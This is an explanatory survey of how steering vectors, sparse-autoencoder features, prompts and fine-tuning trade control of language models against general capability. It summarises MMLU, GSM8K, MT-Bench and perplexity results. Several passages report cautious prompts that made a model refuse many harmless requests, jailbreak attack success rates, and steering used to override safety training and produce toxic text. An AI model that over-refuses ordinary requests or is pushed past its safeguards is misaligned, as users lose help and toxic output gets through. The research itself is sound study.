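# What controlling a language model costs in general capability: the studies of 2024 and what followed

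## What does it mean to control a language model, and how is the cost measured?

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Developers train it on an enormous body of writing and then want it to behave in particular ways, such as following instructions or refusing dangerous requests. A control intervention is any deliberate change to the model, its internal states or its input that aims to alter one kind of behaviour. These changes tend to affect other behaviour too. For example, a model pushed towards refusing dangerous requests may also become worse at arithmetic. A model's general capability is how well it does work unrelated to the targeted behaviour, and the capability cost of an intervention is the fall in general capability compared with the same model without it. Several studies of 2024 measured this cost for many of the methods then in use.

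### Inside a language model

A model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. After "The capital of France is", almost all the probability falls on "Paris". Software picks a likely token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. An answer of a few paragraphs takes several hundred of these predictions, and each depends on everything the model has already written.

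A language model processes text through a stack of layers, a few dozen in the mid-sized models that researchers usually experiment on. At each layer, a list of several thousand numbers, called the hidden state, represents the text so far. Each layer modifies the list and passes it to the next, and a last step converts the final list into probabilities for the next token. The changes each layer makes depend on the model's weights, billions of numbers that are set during training and ordinarily stay fixed afterwards. Someone who wants different behaviour can therefore change the input, the weights or the hidden states.

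### Kinds of control intervention

The easiest way to control a language model is to change its input by writing instructions or examples into the prompt, the text the model reads before it answers. This leaves the model itself unchanged, so removing the prompt restores its original behaviour. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) placed 14 invented conversations, totalling about 4,600 words, before the user's text. In each conversation, an assistant was polite, helpful and accurate. None showed the assistant refusing a dangerous request, but the models still often avoided harmful behaviour.

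Further training changes the weights. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) pointed out that continuing a web page and following an instruction are different tasks. A model that has only learned the first may therefore be poor at the second. The OpenAI team started from GPT-3 and first trained it to imitate answers that hired contractors had written. Contractors then ranked several answers to the same prompt, and the team trained a second model to predict those rankings. Finally, the team trained the language model to produce answers that the second model scored highly. At the largest size, people preferred the resulting model, InstructGPT, to GPT-3 about 85% of the time.

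A steering vector leaves the weights alone and changes the hidden states while the model runs. A common recipe begins with pairs of texts that differ in one behaviour, such as a refusal and a compliant answer to the same request. The researcher records the hidden states at some layer, averages them over all the refusals and over all the compliant answers, and subtracts one average from the other. The result is a fixed direction $v$, which the researcher adds to the hidden state $h$ during use:

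$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

The number $\alpha$ is the steering strength. A larger value pushes harder towards refusal, and a negative one pushes away from it. The method relies on the hypothesis that models represent concepts such as truthfulness, refusal and sentiment as directions in the space of their hidden states. According to *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs* (Braun, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2024), the method is attractive because it needs much less data than further training and leaves the model's parameters unchanged. But the plain version adds the same vector whatever the user asks, so a question about fractions gets the same push as one about explosives.

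Researchers can also look for directions without choosing a behaviour beforehand, by training a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns to express each hidden state as a sum of a few features. Each feature is one direction, often active on a recognisable topic or behaviour, and its activation is the amount of that direction in a given hidden state. Clamping a feature means holding its activation at a chosen value whatever the input. If a feature is active when the model is about to decline a request, clamping it at a high value should make the model decline more. If the activation would have been $a$ and the researcher clamps it at $c$, the hidden state moves by $(c - a)$ times the feature's direction. A high clamp therefore moves the hidden state furthest on texts where the feature would have stayed inactive, which often have nothing to do with the behaviour.

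Knowledge editing changes the model's weights, as retraining does, but with a narrower aim. When a company replaces its chief executive, a developer can try to change only the few weights that matter for that fact, so that the model gives the new name. A developer may instead want to remove some of the model's knowledge, such as details about dangerous pathogens, while keeping its knowledge of ordinary biology. The goal in both cases is specificity, which means that the intervention changes its target and nothing else. Any other change in behaviour is an off-target effect.

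### The "alignment tax"

The worry that making an AI behave well makes it less capable is older than these studies. Wiktionary traces the term *alignment tax* to an August 2019 talk by the computer scientist Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. Christiano described a tension between making an AI robustly try to do what its user wants and making it competent. He defined the tax as "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment".

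*Alignment Tax*, an entry by markovial on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, counts extra developer time and computation as part of the tax, along with lost performance. The tax can range from zero, where nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned system, to a maximum where aligning the system makes it useless. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike, who co-led the InstructGPT team, listed three kinds: a performance tax, a development tax and a delay before deployment. Ouyang and colleagues had earlier used the term for performance alone, when their training lowered scores on some public benchmarks. In that narrow sense, an alignment tax is the general capability lost when developers train a model to behave as they intend. It can be negative, since such training sometimes raises scores.

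Leike also proposed measuring the tax by how much more computation the aligned model needs at run time to regain its old performance. If users must always generate two answers and keep the better one, the tax is 100%. This measure can be converted into money, but most of the literature reports benchmark scores instead.

### The yardsticks

No single test covers general capability, so researchers compare a model's scores on a few standard tests with and without the intervention. Four tests are especially common.

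MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law and medicine. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues introduced it in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020). Students gathered the questions, each with four choices, and 14,079 of them form the test. Random guessing scores about 25%. Non-specialists recruited online scored 34.5%, and the team estimated expert-level accuracy at roughly 89.8%, partly by educated guess. Each prompt ends with "Answer:", and the evaluator counts whichever of the letters A, B, C and D the model gives the highest probability as its answer, so the model never has to write a sentence.

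GSM8K tests models on arithmetic word problems. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced it with 8,500 grade-school problems, about 1,000 of them for testing. A typical problem asks how many cookies each person gets if four batches of two dozen are shared among 16 people. Solutions take two to eight steps, and only the final number is graded. The test is sensitive to small losses in accuracy because a mistake at any step can spoil the answer, and Cobbe and colleagues observed that the models of the time could not recover from one. If errors at different steps are independent, an intervention that lowers the chance of getting each step right from 98% to 95% lowers the chance of getting through eight steps from 85% to 66%. The score also depends on the model writing out its steps. When the team trained a mid-sized model to give only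 the answer, its success rate dropped from 20.6% to 5.2%.

MT-Bench comes closest to ordinary use. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced its 80 questions, which cover eight categories, including writing, roleplay, coding and mathematics. Each question has a follow-up. For example, one asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii, and its follow-up asks for a rewrite in which every sentence begins with the letter A. There is no answer key, so a strong language model grades the replies. *SafeTuneBed* (2025), a toolkit for comparing safety training methods, uses a typical set-up in which the grader rates each reply from 1 to 10 and the final score is the average.

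Zheng and colleagues built the test because users noticed differences between models that exam scores didn't reflect. They gave a multiple-choice question about the US central bank to LLaMA-13B, trained only to continue text, and Vicuna-13B, a version trained further on conversations. Both answered that the money supply would increase. When asked how this affected daily life, with three examples, LLaMA repeated variations on the phrase "increasing the money supply", while Vicuna discussed interest rates, inflation and employment. An intervention could damage a model's writing in a similar way without changing its MMLU score.

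As a grader, GPT-4 agreed with human judges more than 80% of the time, about as often as the humans agreed with each other. It was weaker on mathematics, where it accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials, or in 3 of 20 when given a reference solution. Graders can also reward padding. When Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained lists and added a reworded copy of each list, two of the three graders favored the padded answers 91% of the time, while GPT-4 did so 9% of the time. A grader that rewards padding might miss some of the damage in a model that has begun to repeat itself. Absolute ratings also vary with the grader, so the safe comparison is between the same model with and without the intervention, under one grader.

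Perplexity needs neither questions nor a grader. The researcher takes an existing text of $N$ tokens and looks up the probability $p$ that the model assigned to each token, given the ones before it:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right)$$

If the model gives every token a probability of one in ten, the perplexity is 10; at one in twelve it is 12. A lower perplexity means the text was more predictable to the model. The measure takes little compute and picks up small disturbances, but the choice of text matters. As Braun and colleagues note, a model steered away from toxic language will probably have a higher perplexity on toxic text, which is a sign of success rather than damage. Unlike GSM8K, perplexity does not show how a model's own mistakes accumulate, because the model predicts each token from good prose written by someone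 else.

### Wrong answers and refusals

Suppose a user asks how to kill a frozen process on a Linux computer. After an intervention, the model might give a command that does not work, or it might refuse to help with killing. Neither response helps the user, but the wrong command can do more harm because the user may believe it. It also suggests that the intervention has disturbed the model's knowledge or reasoning. When the model refuses a harmless request, which researchers call over-refusal, it may still have the knowledge, and the intervention has changed which requests it will answer.

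The measures mix up these faults in different ways. MMLU in its original form does not register refusals, because the evaluator compares only the four answer letters. On GSM8K a refusal contains no final number and counts as an error, so a lower score could mean worse arithmetic or more refusals. An MT-Bench grader will presumably give a refusal a low rating, but the average score does not show the reason. Perplexity on a fixed text cannot detect refusals because the model writes no reply. To find out what an intervention broke, researchers have to count refusals separately, on plainly harmless requests.

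### What a ten-point fall means

Take an invented model that scores 65% on MMLU and 55% once somebody steers it. It has lost 10 percentage points. Relative to where it started it has lost 10/65, or about 15%. But a model that knew nothing would still get 25%, so only 40 of the original 65 points reflected any ability, and the model has lost a quarter of those. With $s_0$ for the score before, $s_1$ for the score after and $g$ for the score from guessing, the loss above guessing is

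$$\frac{s_0 - s_1}{s_0 - g} = \frac{65 - 55}{65 - 25} = 25\%$$

All three figures are correct, but the same result can look mild or serious depending on which one a paper reports. The figures differ more for weak models. If the model had dropped from 35% to 25%, it would still have lost 10 points, but those points would be all the ability the test can detect. On GSM8K, where guesses are almost never right, $g$ is close to zero, so the loss above guessing is nearly the same as the relative loss.

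### The claim of late 2024

Braun and colleagues wrote in a post on 23 November 2024 that steering harms a model's general capabilities in most cases. They also criticized many papers on steering for not measuring this harm, or for measuring it in ways that understate it. The post drew largely on work from two research groups, KASL and UCL DARK.

Braun and colleagues cite three other teams as evidence of the harm. Cooper Stickland and colleagues found that steering worsened replies to MT-Bench questions, in some cases by as much as if the model had originally been trained with half the computation. Von Rütte and colleagues found higher perplexity on good-quality text, and Panickssery and colleagues found worse writing at large steering strengths. Braun and colleagues say that their own experiments also consistently showed degradation, often severe. This is decent evidence that steering can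 do damage, but weaker evidence that it does so "in most cases". The Panickssery result, for example, concerns large strengths, so gentle steering might still do little harm. Braun and colleagues also complain that papers leave out measurements of this harm, but they don't count how many do. Their claim covers only steering vectors, so prompts, training and knowledge edits need separate evidence.

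The post also criticizes researchers for mostly testing steering on multiple-choice questions, where it looks more effective than it does when the model writes freely. A paper could then overstate the gain in control as well as understate the loss in capability.

Braun and colleagues recommend that every steering paper report side effects, for instance by running tiny versions of popular benchmarks and measuring the change in perplexity on good text such as OpenAssistant Conversations, a public collection of assistant dialogues. They also ask for tests in more realistic settings, such as open-ended questions and conversations of several turns, and for examples where a method fails. Tiny benchmarks give up precision, since a score of 65% on 100 questions has a margin of error of about 9 points either way, compared with less than 1 point on the full MMLU test. Asking the model the same questions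 with and without steering narrows the margin of error for the difference, but a test that small still detects a collapse much more reliably than a loss of two or three points.

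## How much capability does adding a steering vector cost?

The loss of capability depends mostly on the steering strength. Low strength often reduces capability only slightly, while high strength can make a model invent facts or repeat itself. Some behaviours barely change at low strength, though, so the loss of capability is a practical problem when steering them.

### Making a vector and adding it

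Imagine a model whose hidden state has only two numbers, and a researcher who wants it to refuse more requests. At one layer, the hidden states are (4, 1) and (6, 3) on two refusals, and (1, 2) and (1, 4) on two compliant answers. The refusals average (5, 2) and the compliant answers (1, 3). Subtracting the compliant average from the refusal average gives the steering vector:

$$v = (5, 2) - (1, 3) = (4, -1)$$

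A user then asks about fractions, and the hidden state at that layer is $h = (2, 3)$. Adding the vector at a steering strength of $\alpha = 0.5$ gives $h' = h + \alpha v = (4, 2.5)$, and $\alpha = 2$ gives $(10, 1)$. The weaker steering moves the first number into the range of the refusals. The stronger steering moves it to 10, although it never exceeded 6 in the recorded texts. The stronger steering also lowers the second number from 3 to 1, even though that number seems to have little to do with refusing, since it was 1 in one refusal and 3 in the other. If later layers use the second number for arithmetic, the model may now get the fractions wrong.

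In *Steering Without Side Effects*, Stickland, Lyzhov and colleagues (2024) find it unsurprising that steering can damage a model's general capability, because it produces hidden states that the model never encountered in training.

In a real model, the researcher also has to choose the example texts used to make the vector, and the layers and tokens at which to add it. Teams make these choices differently, and their vectors differ in length, so a strength of 1 changes the model's activations by different amounts in different studies.

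### The checks of 2023

The first steering papers reported almost no loss of general capability. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023), Turner, Thiergart and colleagues built each vector from a single pair of prompts. In their best-known example, they subtracted the hidden states for "Hate" from those for "Love" and added the difference near the start of the user's text. When the text began "I hate you because", the unsteered model continued with an insult and the steered model with a declaration of love.

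To look for side effects, the team used a vector that made GPT-2-XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, write about weddings. They had the model predict a word in each of 29,774 factual sentences from the ConceptNet dataset, and steering barely changed how often the right word was among its top guesses. Perplexity fell on sentences from wedding-related documents and stayed about the same on sentences from unrelated ones.

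This is weak evidence that steering generally does little harm to capability. Turner and colleagues ran the wedding vector at a strength of 1, while they usually searched between 3 and 20 for a strength that worked. Testing the prediction of one word also does not measure how errors build up over a long answer, and they acknowledged that they had not examined the effect on reasoning.

Their own sentiment experiments, which a later version of the paper extended to newer models, do show a loss of fluency. The task was to continue film reviews with the opposite sentiment. When OPT, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, had to turn positive reviews negative, steering raised its success rate from 17.5% to 43.2% and the perplexity of its text, measured by a separate OpenAI model, from 8.95 to 24.2. When LLaMA-3-8B had to turn negative reviews positive, success rose from 41.7% to 66.9% and perplexity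 from 6.09 to 15.2. Some of the rise in perplexity may be harmless, since a positive ending to a negative review is improbable however well the model writes it. The team still described fluency as worse under every steering method they compared.

In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) computed a steering vector from hundreds of pairs of texts. Both texts in a pair contained the same two-option question, but one ended with the letter of the answer that showed the behaviour and the other ended with the other letter. The team recorded the hidden state at that letter in each text and averaged the differences over all the pairs to get a less noisy vector. Because the rest of the text was identical within each pair, most irrelevant differences cancelled out. They then added the vector at every token after the user's prompt.

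Adding steering vectors worked well on the kind of question used to build them. One behaviour tested was corrigibility, a model's willingness to let developers change it. In Llama 2 13B Chat, a strength of 1 raised the average probability of the corrigible answer from 0.57 to 0.83, and a strength of −1 lowered it to 0.45.

To test whether steering reduced general capability, Panickssery and colleagues drew ten questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects, cut the answer options from four to two, and measured the average probability the model gave to the correct answer. This was 0.63 without steering and ranged from 0.57 to 0.65 when each of seven vectors was added or subtracted. They concluded that steering did not significantly affect performance.

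The 14 steered results average only about 0.014 below the unsteered one, which supports the claim that steering does little harm. The worst case, subtracting the hallucination vector, looks more harmful because it lowered the score from 0.63 to 0.57. Guessing between the two options gives 0.5, so this removed almost half of the model's margin over guessing. Stickland and colleagues later cited this simplified MMLU test as evidence that steering does reduce performance, although they credited the test to Turner's team.

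The check also covered only strengths of 1 and −1. Panickssery and colleagues limited the range because stronger steering had lowered the quality of longer answers, according to both GPT-4's ratings and human reading. Their MMLU result therefore applies to strengths at which they already knew the model wrote acceptably.

### Llama 2 on MT-Bench

In June 2024, Stickland and colleagues measured what happens beyond that range. Llama-2-chat-7b had already been through extensive safety training, and they wanted to make it even harder to jailbreak, or trick into giving answers it was trained to refuse.

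They built the vector from pairs of good and bad replies to harmful requests, using the hidden state at the last token of each reply. When running the model, they added the vector at every token and in layers 2 to 22 of the model's 32. That is a much broader intervention than Panickssery's, which changed a single layer.

They measured resistance to attacks by the success rates of two sets of attacks, and loss of general capability by the change in MT-Bench score. Although the formula suggests that the steering strengths should be positive, those in their results are negative, so −0.75 is the strongest push towards refusal.

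| Intervention on Llama-2-chat-7b | Strength | Success, first attack set | Success, second attack set | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.3% | 92% | 6.53 |
| Steering | −0.25 | 19.5% | 88% | 6.24 |
| Steering | −0.5 | 19.3% | 86% | 6.05 |
| Steering | −0.75 | 17.6% | 74% | 4.67 |
| "Suspicious instruction" prompt | 0 | 11.6% | 90% | 3.54 |
| "Suspicious user" prompt | 0 | 15.2% | 88% | 4.44 |

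With the strongest steering, the model lost 1.86 points on MT-Bench. Since the scale starts at 1, that is about a third of the way from its original score to the lowest possible one. The same steering reduced the attack success rate by less than three percentage points on the first attack set and by 18 on the second. The second set had only 50 requests, so the 18-point drop means nine fewer successful attacks.

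Going from no steering to −0.5 lowered capability by about half a point, and going on to −0.75 lowered it by another 1.38. But that last step also brought most of the safety improvement, including 12 of the 18 percentage points on the second attack set. A developer who stopped at −0.5 would keep most of the model's quality but get very little extra safety. Across these four points, the loss grows faster than linearly, which is consistent with a theory, covered in a later section, that it grows with the square of the steering strength.

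Part of the gain on the first attack set may come from damage to the model. A language model graded the replies to those attacks and was instructed to count nonsensical output as free of problems. A model too damaged to write a coherent harmful answer would therefore count as safe. Stickland and colleagues do not report how often this happened.

The fall to 4.67 on MT-Bench is also ambiguous. A vector built from refusals could easily make the model refuse more harmless questions, and the average score does not distinguish those refusals from poor answers.

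Light retraining on the same pairs of replies, mixed with ordinary conversations, reduced capability much less. It lowered the attack success rates to 14.3% and 78% and left the MT-Bench score at 6.43. Steering at −0.75 did slightly better on the second attack set and worse on everything else. Stickland and colleagues regard steering as a useful addition to retraining rather than a replacement for it, and most of their paper is about KL-then-steer, a method that trains the model to lose less capability when the vector is added.

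### What is a point on MT-Bench worth?

In their 2024 post, Braun and colleagues repeated the comparison with halved computation from a footnote by Stickland and colleagues. The footnote uses the loss of one MT-Bench point as its example but gives no calculation. It refers to pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to continue text. More pre-training normally produces a better model, so one can express a lost point as the smaller amount of pre-training that would have led to the same score.

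Scores for other models suggest that losing one point is equivalent to more than halving the computation used in pre-training. Zheng and colleagues report 6.00 for Vicuna-7B and 6.39 for Vicuna-13B. Both started from LLaMA models pre-trained on a trillion tokens and had the same further training on conversations. Computation grows roughly with the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so the larger model took nearly twice as much, yet it scored only 0.39 points higher. *A Teacher Is Worth A Million Instructions* (2024) reports 6.86 for Llama 2 Chat with 70 billion parameters, which is 0.33 above the score Stickland and colleagues measured for the version with 7 billion. Scores from different papers are not strictly comparable, but on either comparison a loss of 1.86 points is equivalent to far more than a halving of computation.

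MT-Bench scores depend much more on conversational training than on pre-training, which weakens all such conversions. Before conversational training, LLaMA-7B scored 2.74 and LLaMA-13B, pre-trained with nearly twice the computation, scored 2.61. Conversational training raised the smaller model's score to about 6. A steered model could therefore fall to 4.67 by losing some conversational skill while keeping most of what it learned in pre-training. The footnote gives a sense of how serious the loss is for a user, but little indication of how much knowledge the model has lost.

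### Cautious prompts and a cheap vector

The obvious alternative to steering is to tell the model to be careful. Stickland and colleagues tried this with two system prompts, instructions that a developer places before the conversation. In one, they told the model that the next instruction seemed suspicious and reminded it that it could refuse. In the other, they told it that the user had a suspicious record and asked it to be extremely cautious.

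Both prompts lowered the MT-Bench score more than the strongest steering did, to 3.54 and 4.44. The researchers read the replies and found that the model was refusing too many harmless requests, so many users with ordinary questions would get no help while such a prompt was in place. They had expected the warning about the user to cause fewer refusals, because a suspicious person can still ask an innocent question, and its higher score fits that expectation.

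The prompts also protected against different attacks. The warning about the instruction cut the success rate of the first set of attacks to 11.6%, well below the lowest rate achieved by steering alone. It made almost no difference to the second set, where 90% of attacks still succeeded, compared with 74% under the strongest steering. Adding a weak refusal vector to either prompt raised the MT-Bench score by about a quarter of a point, a surprising result for a vector meant to make the model more cautious.

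Some prompts reduce general capability very little. The same team also tried to reduce sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user whether or not the user is right. They added a randomly chosen answer, presented as the user's suggestion, to multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions. The unmodified model picked the suggested answer 71% of the time. A prompt telling it to use its own judgment reduced this to 56% and lowered its MT-Bench score by only 0.08 points.

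Steering did better still. With a vector built from 40 pairs of sycophantic and correct answers, applied at a strength of −1, the model followed the suggestion 41% of the time, and its accuracy rose from 28% to 37%. Its MT-Bench score was 6.45, the same as with the prompt. At −1.5, it followed the suggestion 28% of the time, but its accuracy fell to 33% and its MT-Bench score to 6.13.

The same method, on the same model, therefore reduced capability only a little for one behaviour but a lot for another. One plausible reason is that Llama 2's developers had already trained it hard to refuse harmful requests. That training may have used up the easy improvements, so that only strong steering could achieve more. The results suggest that the developers had not given sycophancy comparable attention, since the model agreed with a random suggestion most of the time.

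### Newer models

Llama 2 came out in 2023, and steering might harm newer models less. In *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (June 2026), Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues tested Qwen3 models with 0.6, 8 and 14 billion parameters and SmolLM3 with 3 billion. They tested both the base version of each model, which only continues text, and the instruction-tuned version, which is further trained to follow requests.

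The main task was to make a model write about one of 60 concepts, such as carrots or golf, when the prompt was something general like "Describe a place". The team compared three steering methods:

- the averaging method of Panickssery and colleagues, applied at every layer;
- a method that trains a classifier to tell texts about the concept from other texts, and pushes along the direction it finds;
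- a method that learns how to rescale and shift the hidden states so that, taken together, they resemble those of texts about the concept.

The researchers compared these with a prompt that presented the model as a specialist in the concept, and with a short round of fine-tuning on 400 sentences about it. They generated 1,000 texts for every combination of concept, method and model. A separate language model rated each text from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept, for fluency and for how well it followed the prompt. The researchers also rated a sample themselves, and their fluency scores matched that model's in 1,004 of 1,188 cases.

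In the base models, every steering method that succeeded in introducing the concept also made the text much less fluent and made it follow the prompt less well. Much of the damage was repetition. When steered towards carrots, SmolLM3 kept repeating "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot". The averaging method had the best balance of the three, but prompting and fine-tuning both produced more relevant and more fluent text than any steering method.

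The instruction-tuned models stayed fluent, but mainly because steering hardly affected them. They kept following the prompt, and the concept appeared barely more often than without steering. Their texts were mostly indistinguishable from those of the unsteered models. Measuring only the loss of capability would have made steering look nearly harmless, which is a good reason to report that loss together with the effect of steering.

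This resistance is hard to reconcile with the earlier studies, in which Panickssery's and Stickland's teams both changed the behaviour of Llama 2 Chat, which is also instruction-tuned. The tasks may explain the difference. Mentioning carrots is irrelevant to a request to describe a place, so strong training in following instructions would work against it. Such a model might, however, refuse or give a sycophantic answer even without steering. Macocco and colleagues also recommend searching for the best settings for each model and method, so stronger steering might have had more effect on these models, possibly with the usual damage.

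Prompting lost its advantage when the task was to suppress a behaviour rather than add one. The team gave the models prompts that tend to draw out toxic language and compared ways of preventing it. All three steering methods reduced toxicity more than prompting or fine-tuning did, often by a significant margin. Instruction-tuned models responded to steering here as well, though less than the base models. The researchers caution that toxicity was their only test of suppression, and that more elaborate prompts might do better than the ten simple ones they used.

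They also found a problem with a common way of measuring the damage from steering. Many studies use a second model to compute the perplexity of the steered model's output, assuming that fluent text is predictable. Across 48 combinations of model and method, perplexity did not correlate with the fluency ratings. A text that repeated "carrots are carrot" had a perplexity of 4.29, while a well-formed sentence about a rabbit dreaming of the sun had 17.47. Repetition is easy to predict, so a badly damaged model can still score very well.

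This affects the fluency figures of Turner and colleagues, which use the same kind of measurement and may understate or overstate the damage. It does not affect the test that measures the steered model's perplexity on fixed text by other writers. A simpler measure, the number of different words in a text divided by the total number of words, did much better, with a correlation of 0.81 with the fluency ratings.

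### Invented facts in summaries

Steering can damage a summary in ways that are harder to notice than repetition. Joschka Braun, lead author of the November 2024 post that criticized steering research, has since studied summarisation with Eickhoff and Bahrainian. *Beyond Multiple Choice* (Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian, 2025), published at a computational linguistics conference in March 2026, tested steering on summaries of chat conversations, news articles and scientific papers. The researchers used 13 models from the Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. They built vectors for topic, sentiment, toxicity and readability, most of them from 100 pairs of texts, and tried strengths from −5 to 5.

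Topic, sentiment and readability all responded to steering, but the summaries got worse in two stages. The model first invented facts that fit the steering direction. Its unsteered summary of a news article about the airline Finnair described criticism of the company on social media for its claims about flying over Ukraine. When the researchers steered the same small Llama model towards positive sentiment at a strength of 1.5, it wrote that Finnair had received praise for reassuring its passengers. The sentence is fluent, so only someone who knew the article would spot the error. At higher strengths, the summaries broke down into repeated words associated with the vector.

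The researchers counted contradictions with the source by hand in 25 news summaries per setting. For Llama-3.2-1B, the count rose from 4 without steering to 10 under negative sentiment steering and 9 under positive, both at a strength of 1.5. Steering for readability gave 7 and 5. The larger Llama-3.1-8B started from 1 and reached 3 and 4 under sentiment steering. With so few summaries, any single difference could be chance, but seven of the eight steered counts were higher than the same model's unsteered count, and the eighth was equal. The higher counts for sentiment make sense, because a cheerful summary of a grim article needs facts that the article doesn't contain, while simpler wording does not.

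A larger test shows where the damage sets in. The researchers had GPT-5-mini score 250 summaries at each strength, between 0 and 1, while they steered for readability:

| Strength | Faithfulness to the source | Fluency | Simplicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.06 |
| −1 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.17 |
| −0.5 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.41 |
| 0 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
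| 1.5 | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.84 |

A strength of 0.5 made the summaries about as simple as steering could make them, with almost no loss of quality. Strengths above 1 lowered quality without making the summaries simpler, and fluency fell by half between 1 and 2. A strength of −1 achieved most of the possible increase in complexity and lowered quality by a few hundredths of a point. For a property like this, a developer who tests several strengths can find one that gives most of the control and avoids most of the damage.

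Toxicity was different, much as refusal was in Llama 2. The researchers used it to test whether steering could override safety training, and Llama 8B produced hardly any toxic text below a strength of 2. At that strength, the quality of its summaries had already collapsed, and the output often just repeated the same few insults. In both experiments, the behaviour that reduced capability when steered was one that safety training had already shaped, although Stickland's team was reinforcing that training and this team was trying to override it.

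Larger models stayed coherent and faithful at steering strengths that badly damaged small ones. Braun and colleagues also found that steering controlled larger models more effectively, whereas Macocco and colleagues found that it had less effect as models grew. The two studies steered for different things, so both results may be right. Neither tested arithmetic or exam questions, and their evidence of a lasting loss of capability is about writing, faithfulness and following instructions.

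Prompting had a negligible effect on the quality of the summaries. It gave weaker control than steering in the small models and about equal control in the larger ones. Using both worked best. Shifting the average sentiment of Gemma 12B's summaries by about half a point, on a scale from −1 to 1, required a steering strength of about 1.5 without a matching prompt and 0.5 with one.

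## Does steering with single learned features do less damage?

The evidence so far suggests that steering with single learned features does no less damage. Features from a sparse autoencoder behave much like steering vectors. Weak steering does little damage, while strong steering lowers exam scores and makes the writing worse. Researchers have since learned to pick better features, and the best ones outperform vectors made by averaging, but they still score well below a written instruction.

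### How an autoencoder splits a hidden state

A steering vector made from averages includes everything that differs between the two sets of example texts, which is why the refusal vector in the earlier example, (4, −1), also lowered the second number. A sparse autoencoder might supply a direction with fewer unrelated differences.

An autoencoder has two halves. The encoder turns the hidden state $h$ into a long list $z$ of feature activations, and the decoder uses that list to rebuild an approximation $\hat h$ of the hidden state:

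$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Training sets the matrices $W$ and the offsets $b$ to make $\hat h$ match $h$ closely while keeping the number of active features small. The function $\sigma$ replaces low values with zero, so most features are inactive on any given token. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature. O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, used an autoencoder with 24,576 features, eight times the length of the hidden state, and let only 32 be active at once.

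Suppose a much smaller autoencoder has a refusal feature with direction (1, 0), a question feature with direction (0, 1) and a fractions feature with direction (0.6, 0.8). A user asks about fractions, and the hidden state is (2, 3). The autoencoder approximates it as 2.5 times the fractions direction plus 1 times the question direction, which gives (1.5, 3) and leaves an error of (0.5, 0). The refusal feature is inactive until a researcher clamps it at 4. The decoder then turns the edited feature values into (5.5, 3), and adding the error back gives (6, 3). The earlier steering vector, at a strength of 1, would have given (6, 2). Both methods raise the first number to 6, but clamping doesn't change the second.

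Adding the reconstruction error back keeps the edit from deleting whatever the autoencoder failed to capture. Clamping is then a form of vector steering, and it differs from other forms mainly in where the direction comes from.

*Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan, 2026) describes the appeal of single-feature steering as targeted control, with one feature, one direction and an effect people can interpret. The method also needs no pairs of contrasting texts. But an autoencoder has more features than the hidden state has numbers, so some of their directions must overlap. In the example, moving from (2, 3) to (6, 3) also raises the hidden state's component along the fractions direction from 3.6 to 6. A later layer that responds to that direction would react as if the text were more about fractions.

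### Anthropic's test of 29 features

In early work on Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic amplified a feature that responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, and the model began talking about the bridge. In *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), an Anthropic team led by Esin Durmus tested whether such steering also works when measured quantitatively. They chose 29 features, out of millions, related to social bias and politics. They added each feature's direction at nine strengths from −20 to 20 and measured accuracy on MMLU and on PubMedQA, a set of questions about biomedical research.

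Accuracy held up fairly well at steering strengths between −5 and 5 on Anthropic's own scale, and dropped sharply outside that range, sometimes until the model was unusable. To the team's surprise, the range was the same for all 29 features on MMLU, and mostly the same on PubMedQA.

Steering also changed how the model wrote. In one example from the *Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"* (Durmus and colleagues, 2024), the model had to complete the sentence "I asked the nurse a question, and". Without steering, it offered several endings, some with "he" and some with "she". With a feature for gender bias awareness set to a strength of 5, it wrote "she" and explained that nursing has historically been a female profession. At 12, it produced rambling text about men in elementary teaching instead of the nurse.

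The same feature also had unexpected effects within the range that left exam scores intact. The team tested it on BBQ, a set of questions that measures nine kinds of social bias in a model's answers. Raising the strength from −5 to 5 increased the gender-bias score by 10%, although one might expect awareness of bias to reduce it. The age-bias score, which was not the target, rose by 13%. Political features also had off-target effects. A feature for opposition to abortion raised the share of anti-abortion answers by 50 percentage points and the share of anti-immigration answers by about 22. A feature specifically about immigration changed the share of anti-immigration answers by only about 4 points.

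Anthropic attributes such surprises to how researchers label features. A label describes the texts on which a feature is active, but adding the feature's direction may not produce the corresponding behaviour. For example, adding a feature that is active on discussions of discrimination could make a model more discriminatory, less discriminatory, or neither.

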